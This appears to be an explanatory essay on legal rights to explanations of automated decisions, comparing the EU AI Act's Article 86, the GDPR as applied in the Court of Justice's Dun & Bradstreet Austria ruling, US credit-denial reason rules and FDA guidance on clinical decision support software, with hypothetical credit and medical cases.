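The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the right of affected people to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

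This would cover Clara even if a loan officer made the final decision after seeing her score. It would probably not cover Anna, because when software that recommends treatments counts as high-risk, it is usually because it is a medical device and not because it falls under Annex III.

It is unclear whether Clara could use the right today. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and lists no exception for Article 86. It does list one for the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. Clara could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes credit assessment.

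She may not need it, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. This right can apply even when a loan officer is involved. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

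### A phone contract in Vienna

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked how the company had reached its result, and the data protection authority ordered it to explain. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets exempted it from disclosing any more.

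In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law by telling CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had provided no new information.

When CK challenged that refusal, another court noticed that the information the company had given her, including a score, showed that her credit was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation seemed to describe a different calculation from the one used against her, which would make it unfaithful.

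The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what CK could demand. In February 2025, the Court of Justice confirmed "a genuine right to an explanation" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, even if the calculation is complex.

An expert appointed in Vienna wanted the company to disclose the formula, CK's value on each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after CK's, as a check on the explanation. The Court of Justice held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

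It suggested that the Vienna court could also accept an explanation of a credit profile that states how far different personal data "would have led to a different result". This is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, the bank could say that it would have approved Clara with €10,000 more income and the same debt.

The judgment presents this as one acceptable form of explanation, not a requirement. The company doesn't have to choose changes the person could make, so a statement about a different date of birth might qualify. The explanation concerns the decision already taken, so the lender doesn't have to approve Clara once her income rises or warn her about the effect of a car loan.

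A short explanation is easier to understand than a formula but harder to check. The Court's ruling on trade secrets partly solves this, because a judge could compare the formula with what the company told CK, even if she never sees the formula herself. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

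### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. This applies whether a program or a person made the decision. Stating only that she missed the qualifying score is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets out what counts as a reason. The lender must disclose the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. Listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason, the lender must name it even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. A bank whose model relied mainly on Clara's postcode could not list her debt instead.

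The commentary allows several ways of picking the main reasons from a score. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or of all applicants. These two methods can give different reasons. Clara, for example, has an income of €40,000 and a debt of €20,000. Her bank gives 2 points for each €10,000 of income and takes away 3 for each €10,000 of debt. The averages below are invented.

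| Compared with | Average income | Average debt | Clara's shortfall on income | Clara's shortfall on debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | €50,000 | €19,000 | 2.0 points | 0.3 points |
| All applicants | €42,000 | €12,000 | 0.4 points | 2.4 points |

Her main problem is income by the first method and debt by the second. The bank could list both if these were the only two factors, but if there were dozens, the choice of method could determine which four she sees.

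Even an accurate reason doesn't tell the applicant what to do next. The lender doesn't have to describe "how or why" a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may read "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Clara might receive a letter listing "income" and "debt" and still not know how much either must change, whether a change in one would affect the other, or when to reapply. The letter identifies what counted in the past decision, but her chance of getting a different one depends on what she can do and on the rule the bank will use next time.

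Vagueness may have one advantage. In Upadhyay and colleagues' internship experiments, reason codes sometimes led to faster plans than counterfactuals did. But participants could see the timetable of courses and what each would add, whereas Clara would have to guess how many points a second job is worth.

### When medical software counts as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Since 2016, the law has excluded decision support software that meets four conditions:

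- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations.
- It lets her review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance isn't legally binding. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaces one published on 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 version.

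Under the third condition, software may offer a professional a list of options, ranked or unranked, but may not give a specific directive. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics thought the 2022 version added conditions that weren't in the law. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The table applies the guidance to several kinds of software.

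| Software | Status under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments, with its basis and time to review it | Not a device |
| Recommends one antibiotic to a doctor because it is the only appropriate option | FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Analyses a photograph of a skin lesion | Device |
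| Gives treatment recommendations directly to patients | Device |

The exception would probably not cover a program that showed only "Treat" for Anna, because leaving her untreated is also a reasonable option. A program that offered her doctor both options could qualify as non-device software, so the guidance gives developers a reason to do some of what Miller wants. Developers could also add a poor second option to a good recommendation just to qualify, although the new exception gives them less reason to do so.

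Software that advises on urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A program that advised on vasopressin every hour during septic shock would therefore be a device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the revision moved the discussion of automation bias to this condition. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, which data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the output show any missing or unexpected patient data.

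This approach assumes that a professional who can review the basis for a recommendation will rely on her own judgement. Experiments on explanations give only limited support for that assumption. The recommended information would still help a doctor see when the studies included few patients like hers.

### The missing consequences

The table sets these rules against the four things a person needs to know.

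| Rule | Who receives the information | What to do | When | Consequences of alternatives | How far to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and overseers | How to interpret the output | No | No | Accuracy, limits, automation bias |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected people | Main elements of the decision | No | No | No |
| GDPR | Affected people | Procedure and principles behind the decision | No | No, though different data may be shown | No |
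| US credit rules | Affected people | Principal reasons | No | No | No |
| FDA guidance | Health professionals | Basis of the recommendation | Only whether the use is urgent | No | Data, validation, missing inputs |

None of them requires anyone to state what would happen if the person acted differently. The GDPR mentions "envisaged consequences", but these are the consequences of the processing for the person, such as losing a contract. The FDA comes closer with an example of a ranked list of cancer drugs that includes the studies behind the ranking and each drug's warnings. A doctor could work out some of the consequences from these, but the example illustrates how to make a recommendation reviewable and doesn't require an estimate of the patient's outcome under each drug.

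Medical law in many countries requires doctors to discuss reasonable alternatives and their risks before a patient consents to treatment. That duty belongs to Anna's doctor, who has to find figures on those risks elsewhere if a program gives only a risk score.

The law entitles only users of a system, such as the bank, to evidence about its reliability. Clara may learn why the bank refused her but not how often its program wrongly refuses people like her. Knowing that error rate could help her decide whether to contest the result.

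### Is a right to explanation worth having?

The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for Article 86. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people who don't know why a system counted against them can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision, and that the organisations using such systems escape scrutiny. CK's case supports this, because her request led a court to compare the company's account with the assessment behind the refusal, and the two didn't match.

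Article 86 mainly adds a right to explanation for decisions in which a person plays a real part, which are common in lending and hiring. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc before the Act's adoption called Article 86's added value questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but argued that it could still be useful. The Court of Justice has since confirmed the GDPR right, which strengthens the objection.

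Enforcement is a more serious problem. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the judgment of February 2025, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, so a company might reasonably expect most poor explanations to go unchallenged.

A right to explanation also does little to stop a lender from using a bad rule, as long as the lender explains it accurately. An applicant may learn that the age of her car counted against her, but the lender can go on using that factor. The explanation she receives won't show whether the factor works against one ethnic group. Finding that out would take an auditor or a regulator with access to the lender's records.
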